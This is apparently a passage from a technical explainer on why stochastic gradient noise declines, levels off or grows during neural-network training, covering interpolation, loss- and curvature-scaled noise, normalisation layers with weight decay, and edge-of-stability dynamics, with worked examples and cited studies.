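| Condition | Ceiling on the variance where G = 0 |
|---|---|
| Bounded variance | s² |
| Relaxed growth | γ |
| Strong growth | 0 |
| ABC | 2α(f(w) − f*) + γ |
| Blum–Gladyshev | b‖w‖² + c |

### Interpolation and constant steps

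When the noise vanishes at the minimum, SGD no longer needs a shrinking step size. Ma, Bassily and Belkin (2017), in *The Power of Interpolation*, prove this for convex losses. They assume interpolation with a loss of zero at w*, a smoothness constant L₁ for each example's loss, and constants L (smoothness) and μ (strong convexity) for the average loss. With the constant step size η = B/(L₁ + L(B − 1)), the expected loss after t steps is at most

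(L/2)(1 − ημ)ᵗ‖w₀ − w*‖².

In the least-squares problem with consistent labels, L₁ = 4 and L = μ = 2.5. For batches of one example, the step size is 0.25 and the bound is multiplied by 0.375 at each step, so it shrinks about 18,000-fold in ten steps. The exact average factor for d² is smaller, at 0.281. With noisy labels and the same step size, the mean of d² settles at 0.22 instead of shrinking toward zero, so the full-batch gradient has a typical size of 1.2 and the variance stays at about 3.

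Vaswani, Bach and Schmidt (2019), in *Fast and Faster Convergence of SGD for Over-Parameterized Models*, extend the constant-step result to non-convex losses under strong growth. The proof changes one line of the classical argument. The mean squared stochastic gradient is now at most β‖G‖², so a step of size 1/(βL) gives

E f(w′) ≤ f(w) − ‖G‖²/(2βL).

Adding up T steps bounds the average squared gradient by 2βL(f₀ − f*)/T, with no separate noise term. With L = 10, a starting loss 2 above the minimum, 10,000 steps and β = 2, the bound is 0.008, compared with 0.126 for the best constant step under bounded variance. Halving the bound on the gradient norm takes four times as many steps, compared with sixteen times as many under bounded variance.

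Vaswani and colleagues apply this to neural networks only by assuming that strong growth holds. Interpolation alone implies a weaker condition, by the smoothness argument above. They call it weak growth, and it means that the mean squared stochastic gradient is at most a constant ρ times 2L(f(w) − f*). Weak growth rules out noise at a global minimum but allows it at other stationary points. They derive strong growth from weak growth by adding the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which prevents the gradient from being small where the loss is high. The resulting β is ρL/μ, where μ is now the constant in that inequality. If L = 10 and μ = 0.001, β is 10,000 times ρ, so the variance may be thousands of times larger than the squared gradient until both vanish.

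Ma and colleagues consider interpolation realistic for modern networks, because many have more weights than training examples and can drive the training loss close to zero. A large enough model can also fit noisy labels, so these produce a floor only to the extent that the model cannot memorise them. For linear regression with N examples and D weights, both large, Ziyin and colleagues find that label noise adds a floor proportional to 1 − D/N when N exceeds D, and none otherwise. With two examples per weight, the floor is half as high as it would be with far more examples than weights.

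### Noise that scales with the loss

For the squared loss, a short calculation ties the noise to the loss itself. Let h be the network's output for one example and r the residual, h minus the label. The example's loss is ℓ = ½r², and its gradient is r times the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Therefore

‖∇ℓ‖² = r²‖∇h‖² = 2ℓ‖∇h‖².

An example that the network fits perfectly has zero gradient, however sensitive the output is to the weights. If the norm of the output's gradient, ‖∇h‖, never exceeds a constant K, averaging over the examples gives V ≤ 2K²f, where V is the gradient variance and f is the loss. Wojtowytsch (2021) proves bounds of this form in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Noise of Machine Learning Type* and combines such a bound with the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality to show that SGD with a small constant step converges geometrically to zero loss.

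Wojtowytsch calls a fixed K unrealistic for deep networks. The output's sensitivity to the early layers is proportional to the weights of the final layer, so it increases as those weights grow. A more plausible upper bound on the variance is a constant times f(w)(1 + ‖w‖²). If the loss f(w) halves while ‖w‖² grows from 100 to 300, this bound rises by about half.

Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, replace the ceiling with an approximate equality by assuming that an example's loss is uncorrelated with its output gradient. The mean squared gradient is then 2f times the average of ‖∇h‖². They also neglect ‖G‖² relative to the variance, so the same formula approximates the variance. In the least-squares problem with noisy labels, the loss at w* is 0.5 and the squared slope averages 2.5, so the formula gives 2.5, which is exact. With consistent labels, it gives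 6.25d² for the mean squared gradient, but the true value is 8.5d² because loss and slope are correlated, with both larger for the examples with a = 2.

Mori and colleagues tested the prediction in 2021 on a fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing) and a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, both with squared loss and batches of 100. They recorded the loss and the variance once per epoch. The variance was roughly proportional to the loss late in training, but early in training it did not fall with the loss. They attribute the early discrepancy to the other factor in the formula, the average squared output gradient, which was changing at the same time. The predicted proportionality therefore applies only once the output gradients have settled.

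Most image classifiers use a different loss, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Mori and colleagues give a rough argument that the gradient variance is proportional to the average loss in this case too. Suppose the network already fits most examples, and a fraction q still have losses and gradients of ordinary size. Both the average loss and the variance are then proportional to q. In their experiments, the variance followed the loss in the middle of training, though less closely than with squared loss. At very small losses, it followed the square of the loss.

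If the network gives the correct label a probability p close to 1, the loss is about 1 − p, and the gradient with respect to the network's scores is also of order 1 − p. The squared gradient therefore scales with the square of the loss. Once every example has reached this state, a tenfold fall in the loss means roughly a hundredfold fall in the variance, provided the gradients of the scores with respect to the weights stay about the same size. However, cross-entropy never reaches zero at finite weights, because the network would have to assign a probability of exactly 1. The network can only approach exact interpolation by making its scores more extreme.

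### Noise and curvature

The average squared output gradient is also a measure of curvature. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the total curvature over all the weights' directions. For squared loss near a minimum, Mori and colleagues approximate the covariance matrix of the minibatch noise as

C ≈ (2f/B)H.

Adding up the diagonal gives a total variance of about 2f × trace(H) for single examples. The variance can therefore grow while the loss f falls, if the curvature, measured by trace(H), rises by a larger factor. For example, if the loss falls from 1 to 0.1 while the trace rises from 100 to 2,000, the variance doubles from 200 to 400.

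The curvature can change even when the loss does not. For example, if a model with weights u and v outputs uvx for an input x = ±1, its squared output gradient is u² + v². The settings u = v = 1 and u = 10, v = 0.1 give the same outputs and the same loss, but u² + v² is 2 at the first and 100.01 at the second. If the model still has some error, the mean squared gradient is about fifty times larger at the second setting.

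An older argument from statistics links gradient noise to curvature. If a model's predicted probabilities match the true distribution of the data, the covariance of the per-example gradients equals the Hessian at the optimum. Avetisyan, Dvinskikh and colleagues state this identity in *Stochastic Optimization and Data Science* (2026). They separately treat the misspecified case, in which no setting of the model matches the data and the two matrices may differ.

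Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, dispute that the noise covariance C is simply proportional to the Hessian H in deep networks. They point out that the statistical identity requires averaging over random labels, whereas each training image has one fixed label. They also object that multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies H by 10 and C by 100, so no fixed constant can relate the two. This second objection does not apply to the formula of Mori and colleagues, because that formula also contains the loss.

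Zhang and colleagues propose a power law instead of proportionality. They predict that, across directions in weight space, the noise along each direction grows as the curvature along it raised to a power between 1 and 2. They reason that the Hessian averages the examples' individual curvatures, while the noise depends on the average of their squares. They trained networks on three, six or ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, then fitted the exponent using the 1,000 directions of highest curvature. The ranges below cover the different numbers of classes, with four runs for each.

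| Dataset and network | Exponent, squared loss | Exponent, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.96–1.07 | 1.14–1.22 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.98–1.03 | 1.31–1.38 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 1.00–1.12 | 1.27–1.51 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1.00–1.04 | 1.08–1.10 |

For squared loss, the noise in each direction is roughly proportional to the curvature, though a few of the exponents fall slightly below the predicted minimum of 1. Cross-entropy deviates from proportionality, and the size of the deviation depends heavily on the network. With an exponent of 1.5, for example, a direction with 100 times the curvature has 1,000 times the noise. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the losses to the examples with the highest individual curvature, which under cross-entropy also tend to line up with the sharpest directions of the whole loss. When they replaced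 each example's largest curvature with the average, the cross-entropy exponent dropped towards 1 and the squared-loss result barely changed.

These exponents compare directions within one network at one moment. They don't measure how the total variance changes between epochs, so they have little effect on the loss-times-curvature argument about training over time. But they make it less reliable to use a measured trace in the formula for a cross-entropy network, because the noise may be concentrated in fewer directions than the curvature.

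Wang and Wu (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Noise Geometry in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, had already criticised the formula as a description of the whole covariance matrix, but showed that a weaker version holds. They compare the noise's actual effect on the loss after one step with the effect the formula implies. For linear models with many-dimensional Gaussian inputs and enough examples, the ratio of the two is close to 1. For two-layer networks, the activation function sets limits on the ratio that don't depend on the number of weights. If the activation's slope ranges from 0.5 to 1, for example, the ratio is between about a quarter and 4. That uncertainty matters little when the loss has fallen a thousandfold, but it could hide or reverse a predicted doubling.

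### When to expect decline, a floor or growth

Theory most clearly predicts that gradient variance will decline when the model can fit every example, training is approaching such a fit, and the output gradients have stopped growing. With squared loss, if the loss then falls a hundredfold, the variance should too.

Label noise that the model cannot fit keeps the gradient variance above zero at the minimum, and weight decay can do the same even when the labels are perfect. In the least-squares problem with consistent labels and w* = 1, every example's loss gradient is zero at w = 1. Adding a penalty of ¼w² to the loss moves the minimum to w = 5/6, where the two kinds of example have loss gradients of −1/6 and −2/3, and the variance is 0.0625. Ziyin and colleagues find the same distinction for general models near a minimum. The noise vanishes if the training loss is zero and there is no penalty,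 but otherwise a term proportional to the remaining loss persists.

The variance can increase during training even under the strong growth condition, because the condition bounds it by a multiple of the squared full-batch gradient, which can itself increase. Suppose half the examples have the loss 0.5x²/(1 + x²) and half have 1.5x²/(1 + x²). All have their minimum at x = 0, and the variance is always a quarter of the squared full-batch gradient. The average loss is the earlier example x²/(1 + x²), whose gradient grows more than eightfold as x moves from 3 down to 1, so the variance grows 69-fold while the loss falls.

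In a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the mean squared gradient can instead grow because the scores become more sensitive to the weights. With ten classes, an untrained network that gives each class a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3, and its squared gradient with respect to the scores is 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9. Suppose it later fits 95 per cent of the examples almost perfectly and is confidently wrong on the other 5 per cent, with a loss of 5 on each. The average loss is then about 0.25. Each wrong example has a squared score gradient of about 2, so the average over all examples is about 0.1, a ninth of its initial value. If the squared slopes of the scores with respect to the weights have grown twentyfold, the mean squared gradient with respect to the weights has roughly doubled.

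## Why normalisation layers and weight decay can make gradients grow

When a layer is directly followed by a normalisation layer, shrinking its weights makes its gradient larger without changing the network's predictions. Weight decay shrinks the weights at every step, while gradient updates enlarge them. These effects balance at a smaller weight norm when the learning rate is lower, so lowering the learning rate late in training can make gradients grow.

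### Two properties of a scale-invariant layer

Batch normalisation takes the weighted sums that a unit computes for the examples in a batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling the unit's incoming weights doubles the sums, the mean and the standard deviation, so the result stays the same. Write w for the weights of such a layer, with all the other weights held fixed. The loss then satisfies

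f(cw) = f(w)

for every c > 0. Differentiating with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives

⟨∇f(w), w⟩ = 0.

The gradient is perpendicular to the weights, because moving straight towards or away from the origin does not change the loss. Differentiating with respect to w instead gives c∇f(cw) = ∇f(w), or

∇f(cw) = ∇f(w)/c.

Multiplying the weights by c therefore divides the gradient by c. For example, the loss v²/(u² + v²) depends only on the direction of the weight pair (u, v). At (1, 1) the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is (−0.5, 0.5). At (0.1, 0.1) the loss is still 0.5, but the gradient is (−5, 5).

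Both properties also hold for the loss on any single minibatch, so they apply to the gradient noise. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2025) uses the resulting rule that the noise covariance is proportional to 1/‖w‖². If a layer's weights halve, its full-batch gradient doubles and its gradient variance quadruples. The noise scale, which is the variance divided by the squared gradient, stays the same.

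*Spherical Motion Dynamics* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines the unit gradient, written here as ĝ, as the gradient after rescaling the weights to length 1. Then ‖g‖ = ‖ĝ‖/‖w‖, where ĝ depends only on the weights' direction and ‖w‖ is their length.

Theorems for convex losses also don't apply to scale-invariant layers. Graldi, Orvieto and Koloskova (2026), in *From Learning Rates to Rotational Schedules*, point out that a convex loss can be scale-invariant only if it is constant, because f(w) equals f(cw) for arbitrarily small c, so by continuity the loss at every w would equal the loss at the origin. No single smoothness constant L holds for all weights either, because halving the weights doubles the differences between gradients and halves the distances, which quadruples L. A small gradient also doesn't by itself show that the network has improved, since multiplying the weights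 by 1,000 divides the gradient by 1,000 and leaves every prediction unchanged.

### The balance between weight decay and gradient steps

With weight decay λ, an SGD step is

w′ = (1 − ηλ)w − ηg.

The gradient is perpendicular to the weights, so Pythagoras's theorem gives the new length:

‖w′‖² = (1 − ηλ)²‖w‖² + η²‖g‖².

Weight decay shortens the weight vector and the gradient step lengthens it. If the two effects cancel, then

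(2ηλ − η²λ²)‖w‖² = η²‖g‖².

For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, the term η²λ² is 200,000 times smaller than 2ηλ. Dropping it leaves the equilibrium ratio

‖g‖/‖w‖ = √(2λ/η).

In *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, Van Laarhoven (2017) used this balance to predict the length of the weight vector. Defazio derived the gradient-to-weight ratio from it, and found in 2025 that the normalised layers of a ResNet-50 approach the predicted ratio. The predicted ratio is the same for every normalised layer, whatever its size or depth. With λ = 0.0001, it is about 0.045 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.45 at 0.001.

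The ratio alone doesn't determine the gradient norm. Substituting ‖g‖ = ‖ĝ‖/‖w‖ gives

‖w‖ = (η‖ĝ‖²/(2λ))^¼ and ‖g‖ = (2λ/η)^¼ ‖ĝ‖^½.

The table shows the equilibrium values for λ = 0.0001 if the unit gradient has length 1 throughout.

| Learning rate | Ratio ‖g‖/‖w‖ | Weight norm | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 4.73 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 2.66 | 0.38 |
| 0.001 | 0.45 | 1.50 | 0.67 |

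Cutting the learning rate a hundredfold multiplies the gradient norm by 100^¼, or about 3.2, and divides the weight norm by the same factor. The layer's full-batch gradient also grows 3.2 times and its variance tenfold, if both are unchanged at unit weight norm. This growth can hide a real flattening of the loss. If ‖ĝ‖ fell tenfold during the same hundredfold cut, the equilibrium gradient norm would be the same as before the cut.

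A scale-invariant layer with weight decay has no stationary point. The loss gradient is perpendicular to the weights and the decay term λw is parallel to them, so they cannot cancel. Their sum has length at least λ‖w‖, which is zero only at w = 0, where normalisation would divide by zero.

### Momentum, and why real runs lag behind

Image classifiers usually train with momentum, which replaces g in the update with a running sum v ← βv + g, typically with β = 0.9. Each gradient then moves the weights by ηg at the current step, βηg at the next, and so on, for a total of ηg/(1 − β). With β = 0.9, a learning rate of 0.1 therefore acts like a rate of 1, and the equilibrium ratio for λ = 0.0001 is 0.014 instead of 0.045. Defazio notes that the effective rate stays at η if the software multiplies each new gradient by 1 − β before adding it.

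When the learning rate drops, the equilibrium ratio changes immediately but the weights do not. Weight decay removes only a fraction ηλ of their length per step, and the gradient steps work against it. If the rate falls by a factor of k, the weight norm has to shrink by a factor of k^¼, which takes at least

ln(k)/(4ηλ)

steps, where η is the new, lower rate. Wan and colleagues derive this minimum and show that momentum multiplies it by 1 − β.

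The table applies it to the common ImageNet schedule, which starts at a learning rate of 0.1 and cuts it tenfold three times. The calculation assumes λ = 0.0001, β = 0.9, a batch of 256 (about 5,000 steps per epoch) and a constant unit gradient. The last column shows the largest increase in gradient norm that shrinking weights can cause in each stage.

| New learning rate | Epochs at this rate | Minimum epochs to reach equilibrium | Largest rise in gradient norm |
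|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30 | 12 | 78% |
| 0.001 | 20 | 115 | 11% |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 1,150 | 0.5% |

In this run, the hundredfold cut in the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 can roughly double the gradient, but not multiply it by 3.2. In 2020, Wan and colleagues observed the same pattern in a ResNet-50 on this schedule. Its layers reached their new equilibrium within 15 epochs of the first cut, but not after either later cut.

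A cosine schedule produces a similar lag. As η approaches zero, the equilibrium ratio rises without limit, while the weights respond more and more slowly. Defazio found that the actual ratios also rise rapidly near the end of training with this schedule, but no longer follow the prediction closely.

Weights can also be out of equilibrium at the start of training. *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they tend to grow or shrink across the whole network at initialisation and after each drop in the learning rate. If the weights start below their equilibrium length, they grow at first, which shrinks the gradients independently of any change in the loss.

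### AdamW

Language models usually train with a form of Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. AdamW is the version that applies weight decay directly to the weights instead of adding a penalty to the loss. Leaving momentum aside, an AdamW step for a layer with n weights has a length of about η√n, however large the gradient is. Putting η²n in place of η²‖g‖² in the recursion gives the equilibrium norm that Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023) derive in *Rotational Equilibrium*:

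‖w‖ = √(ηn/(2λ)).

With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, a typical individual weight is about 0.07. The equilibrium weight norm varies with the square root of the learning rate instead of the fourth root, so cutting the learning rate eventually affects the gradient more. For Adam with a penalty in the loss, the dependence is between these two.

| Optimiser | Equilibrium weight norm | Gradient growth after a hundredfold cut |
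|---|---|---|
| SGD, with or without momentum | Proportional to η^¼ | 3.2 times |
| Adam with a penalty in the loss | Proportional to η^⅓ | 4.6 times |
| AdamW | Proportional to η^½ | 10 times |

These factors again assume full equilibrium and a constant unit gradient. If λ is 0.1 and the learning rate drops from 0.001 to 0.00001, the weights need at least 2.3 million steps to shrink tenfold, but Donaghy and colleagues trained their language model for about 81,000 steps.

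Under AdamW, the ordinary ratio ‖g‖/‖w‖ no longer has to be the same in every layer, because the balance doesn't depend on the gradient's size. Defazio recovers the value √(2λ/η) by measuring both vectors with a norm that weights each coordinate according to Adam's scaling. The derivation leaves out momentum and assumes that the scaling barely changes between steps.

### The angle as a measure of learning speed

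Since only the direction of a scale-invariant layer's weights affects the output, the natural measure of a step is the angle through which it turns them. For a small SGD step, that angle in radians is about

η‖g‖/‖w‖ = (η/‖w‖²)‖ĝ‖.

The factor η/‖w‖² is the effective learning rate. Without weight decay, if we double the initial weights and quadruple the learning rate, training passes through the same sequence of functions. The gradients are half as large, but the effective learning rate is unchanged.

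At equilibrium, each step of plain SGD turns the weights by an angle of √(2ηλ), whatever the size of the gradient. (Van Laarhoven's paper prints the effective rate as √(η/λ), but the formulas it is based on give √(ηλ), as Wan and colleagues state.) With λ = 0.0001, the angle is about 0.26 degrees at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.026 degrees at 0.001. Cutting the learning rate a hundredfold slows the turning only tenfold in the long run, because the weights shrink and the gradients grow, which partly offsets the cut. Immediately after the cut, before the weights have shrunk, they turn a hundred times more slowly.

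Kosson and colleagues call this state rotational equilibrium and derive the angle for several optimisers. With momentum, it is √(2ηλ/(1 + β)) per step. AdamW turns all normalised layers at the same rate, while Adam with a penalty in the loss turns layers with different gradient sizes at different rates. With the penalty, they measured rates that varied roughly thirtyfold across the layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

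The angle measures how fast a layer is changing, but its equilibrium value does not depend on the loss, so it does not show whether the layer is approaching a minimum. Multiplying the layer's gradient norm by its weight norm gives ‖ĝ‖, which does not depend on the length of the weights and can be used to check whether the loss has flattened.

### Without weight decay

If λ = 0, the recursion becomes

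‖w′‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖g‖²,

so the weight norm rises at every step with a nonzero gradient, and this pushes the gradient down. When the unit gradient is constant, ‖w‖⁴ grows by about 2η²‖ĝ‖² per step. Suppose ‖w‖ and ‖ĝ‖ both start at 1 and plain SGD runs for 450,000 steps at η = 0.1. The weight norm rises to about 9.7 and the gradient norm falls to about a tenth of its starting value, although the loss is as steep in every direction on the unit sphere as it was at the start. An observer who saw only the falling gradient would wrongly conclude that training was converging.

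The effective learning rate falls too. Grosse (2021), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods, Normalization, and Weight Decay*, shows that it eventually declines as one over the square root of the number of steps. The curve is the same for every learning rate η, because a larger η makes the weights grow faster, which cancels its effect. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, describe the same cancellation in language models trained with AdamW. Without weight decay, the weights and their updates both become proportional to the peak learning rate, so their ratio no longer depends on it.

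### Where the theory is only approximate

Van Laarhoven assumed a steady weight norm and took it as a sign that training had converged. Wan and colleagues object that the weights still turn by a fixed angle at every step, so they cannot have converged. They prove that plain SGD brings the weight norm close to its equilibrium if ‖ĝ‖ has a constant mean square and bounded fluctuations, and never comes too close to zero. In a real run the mean square drifts, which moves the equilibrium, and the weight norm can stay close to it only if the drift is slow. A small deviation of ‖w‖² from equilibrium takes about 1/(4ηλ) steps to shrink by a factor of e (about 2.7), which is 25,000 steps at η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001.

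Transformers fit the theory less well than convolutional networks. Most transformers normalise the input to a block of layers, so a linear layer's output often reaches other operations before any normalisation, and rescaling that layer's weights changes what the network computes. Defazio nonetheless treats every linear layer except the last as normalised. In 2023, Kosson and colleagues found that layer weights in a small GPT-2 language model often rotated at close to the predicted rate. In 2026, Graldi and colleagues still described scale invariance in transformers as an approximation, but a useful one. By modelling how weight norms change, they correctly predicted which learning-rate schedules would work better in language models of up to 720 million weights.

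Chou (2025), in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*, disputes that the geometric explanation applies to transformers. Chou trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with AdamW and, after every step, removed the increase in weight norm caused by the perpendicular part of the step. Accuracy was 77.15 per cent with this change and 77.45 per cent without it, and the weight and gradient norms hardly differed. Chou instead derives the equilibrium by assuming that updates and weights become uncorrelated.

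Momentum may explain the result without contradicting the geometry. Each momentum step overlaps with earlier steps already added to the weights, and much of it therefore points along the weight vector. If successive gradients are uncorrelated and β = 0.9, the perpendicular part of each step accounts for only 1/19 of the growth in ‖w‖². Removing that part would lower the equilibrium weight norm by less than 3 per cent, which would be hard to see in a plot.

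Layers without normalisation, such as the output layer, need a separate explanation because their gradients can have a part that points along the weights. Kosson and colleagues show that this part acts like extra weight decay if it shrinks the weights and like reduced decay if it enlarges them. In their ResNet-50 it enlarged them, and the output layer's weights changed direction more slowly than those of the other layers. Shrinking the output layer's weights changes the predictions, so the equilibrium ratio cannot explain growth in its gradient. If such a layer supplies most of the squared global norm, the logged gradient norm may fall even while the gradients of all the normalised layers are growing.

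## How training loss can level off while the gradient stays above zero

The convergence theorem for non-convex losses assumes that the step size is small enough for the curvature of the loss. Training a neural network often raises the curvature until that assumption fails. The weights can then bounce between points with large gradients while the average loss hardly changes. If the network combines normalisation with weight decay, there may be no stationary point for training to reach.

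### The stability limit

On the one-weight loss ½Sw², gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − ηS at every step. If S exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, so the weight changes sign and moves further from the minimum each time. For η = 0.01, the limit on S is 200. At S = 190, the factor is −0.9 and the weight approaches zero. At S = 210, the factor is −1.1, and both the weight and its gradient grow more than a hundredfold in 50 steps.

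A quadratic loss with many weights has a separate curvature along each eigenvector of its Hessian, and the largest of these is called the sharpness. Gradient descent diverges if the curvature along even one direction exceeds the limit set by the step size. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues illustrate this in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) with curvatures of 20 and 1. At a step size of 0.09, the limit is about 22 and the weights converge. At 0.11, the limit drops to about 18, and the weights diverge along the sharper direction while still converging along the other.

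For a general loss, Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022) prove in *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent* that, under mild conditions, gradient descent from almost every starting point will not converge to a stationary point whose sharpness exceeds the limit of 2/η. Near such a point, the update increases distances in at least one direction, so only a set of starting points with zero volume leads to it.

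The weights may still reach a flatter minimum. Ahn and colleagues compare two tiny networks, with losses (uv)² and (u tanh v)². Both have minima wherever v = 0, with sharpness 2u². Starting from u = 13 and v = 0.01 with η = 2/150, the first network diverges. In the second, v oscillates around zero while u shrinks, and the weights settle near u = 8.7, where the sharpness has fallen to 150. *Rod Flow* (2026) contains a similar example with the loss √(1 + u²v²). In these cases the gradient reaches zero after an unstable phase.

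### Sharpness near 2/η

In 2021, Cohen and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using full-batch gradient descent. The sharpness tended to rise while it was below 2/η. With η = 0.01, it reached 200 and then hovered there, while the loss went up and down from step to step but declined over longer periods. In another run, they cut η from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new limit of 300. They found the same behaviour, which they call the edge of stability, in convolutional networks and a transformer. With minibatches, the sharpness does not settle at a predictable value, although larger steps and smaller batches keep it lower.

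Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain why the weights don't diverge. Let w̄ be the centre of the bouncing, and suppose the weights are at a distance x from it along the sharpest direction u. Then

∇f(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇f(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w̄).

The middle term changes sign with x, so it causes the bouncing and averages out. The last term keeps its sign, and steps in the opposite direction reduce the sharpness. When the sharpness exceeds 2/η, the bouncing grows until the last term's effect brings the sharpness back below 2/η. The bouncing then shrinks, and the sharpness can rise again.

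Averaging over the bouncing gives a smooth path called the central flow. It follows the gradient of the loss but never enters the region where the sharpness exceeds 2/η. The path closely matched the averaged course of training in several architectures, though less well at very large step sizes.

Bouncing can add much more to the gradient than to the loss. Suppose η = 0.01, the sharpness is 200, the weights bounce 0.001 to either side of the centre, and the gradient at the centre has norm 0.05. The bouncing contributes 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 to the gradient, which brings its norm to about 0.21, but raises the loss by only ½ × 200 × 0.001² = 0.0001. Cohen, Damian and colleagues likewise found that the squared gradient norm in a vision transformer was far smaller along the averaged path than at the actual weights.

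The loss was still falling in those experiments. An example from Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, shows how it can stop falling altogether. The loss is

f(x, y) = ½(y + x)x² − 0.01(x + y),

and η is 0.3. Near x = 0 the loss falls as y grows, but the sharpness is about y, so it rises too. Gradient descent moves to y = 2/η, or about 6.7, and after some fluctuations it stays there. A step increases y if ½x² is below 0.01 and decreases it otherwise, so y can hold steady only if x² averages 0.02. The weight x therefore alternates between about 0.14 and −0.14, and the gradient norm stays at about 0.94. At the midpoint of the bouncing it is only about 0.03.

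Berthier derives the central flow for losses with steep valleys, by a formal expansion that doesn't bound the error. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, also models how the bouncing builds up and dies down. In that model, its width grows exponentially while the sharpness is above 2/η and shrinks exponentially while it is below. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, derive the central flow and a model that follows pairs of consecutive iterates from one function of two weight settings:

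f(w) + f(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η).

Setting its derivatives to zero gives w′ = w − η∇f(w) and w = w′ − η∇f(w′). Either w and w′ are the same stationary point, or gradient descent alternates between them forever. In such a two-step cycle, the gradient norm at each point is the distance between the points divided by η. In Berthier's example, this is 0.28/0.3 ≈ 0.93.

### Cycles and long-run averages

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, give an even simpler example:

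f(a, b) = 100 sin(a) sin(b).

At each minimum, such as a = π/2 and b = −π/2, the loss is −100 and the curvature is 100 in every direction, so the stability limit is η = 0.02. Near a minimum, each step multiplies the weights' displacement from it by about 1 − 100η. At η = 0.01, this factor is zero and gradient descent converges very quickly. At η = 0.04, it is −3, so the updates push the weights away from every minimum. Zhang and colleagues found that, over 2,000 steps, the weights ended up moving among a few points. The loss and the gradient norm kept fluctuating, but their running averages levelled off, with the average gradient norm above zero.

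A step size of η = 0.025 produces a cycle that is easy to calculate. With b fixed at −π/2, the loss is −100 sin(a), and a alternates between π/2 + 1.13 and π/2 − 1.13. At both points the loss is about −43 and the gradient norm is about 90. The loss in a training log would be constant, even though the minimum of −100 lies halfway between the two points. At η = 0.04 even the two-step cycles are unstable, so the motion is more complicated.

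Zhang and colleagues describe training that settles in this way by looking at how a run divides its time among weight settings. A probability distribution over weight settings is an invariant measure if drawing weights from it and taking one training step gives the same distribution. For the two-step cycle, the invariant measure gives each point a probability of one half. Each step swaps the two points, so the distribution stays the same although the weights keep moving.

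Their theorem shows that, with high probability, the average change in loss per step over the first n steps of SGD with weight decay shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, up to a constant. The proof needs no smoothness constant, so it covers networks with ReLU activations. It requires the weights to start small enough for weight decay to keep them in a bounded region, where the loss is bounded too. The changes add up to the first loss minus the last, plus random fluctuations from sampling. If the loss always lies between 0 and 10, for example, that difference adds at most 0.001 to the average after 10,000 steps. A separate version of the theorem covers batch normalisation.

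The conclusion is weak, because it applies equally to a network that learns nothing and fluctuates at a high loss. It also doesn't guarantee that the average loss settles. The average could drift back and forth between 1 and 2, taking longer each time, while its change per step tends to zero. Zhang and colleagues cite a counterexample by Jean-Christophe Yoccoz in which a bounded system's long-run averages have no limit.

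A related calculation shows how large the gradient has to be when the loss is steady. Over one step, the slope lowers the expected loss by η‖G‖², where G is the full-batch gradient, and the curvature raises it by (η²/2)h‖g‖², where g is the minibatch gradient and h is a weighted average of the curvature along the step. Under an invariant measure the two effects cancel on average, so

E‖G‖² = (η/2) E[h‖g‖²].

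Zhang and colleagues derive a relation of this kind and use a simplified form of it to interpret the edge of stability. Without sampling noise, g equals G, so for the loss to stay level, h must average 2/η when weighted by the squared gradient. Ahn and colleagues report that the curvature along the gradient oscillates near that value in unstable full-batch training. With noise, the gradient can stay above zero at much lower curvature. For example, if η = 0.1, h = 2 and the noise adds 1 to the mean squared minibatch gradient, then ‖G‖² = 0.1(‖G‖² + 1), which gives a full-batch gradient norm of about 0.33.

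### Normalised layers with weight decay

A network with scale-invariant layers and weight decay has no stationary point unless those layers' weights are all zero. The loss gradient for those layers is perpendicular to their weights, so it cannot cancel the decay term. Ahn and colleagues state this as a proposition and suggest it as one cause of unstable training.

Normalisation layers usually add a small constant ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which breaks scale invariance near the origin. Stationary points can then exist, but only where the inputs to the normalisation are about as small as ε. Ahn and colleagues estimate the sharpness there at around 1/ε, so with ε = 0.00001, gradient descent could converge to such a point only if the learning rate η were below roughly 0.00002.

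The proposition alone doesn't explain a large gradient, because the decay term can be tiny. The gradient of the loss without the penalty could even be zero. In that case weight decay would keep shrinking the weights without changing the predictions, and any later gradient would turn the weights through a larger angle.

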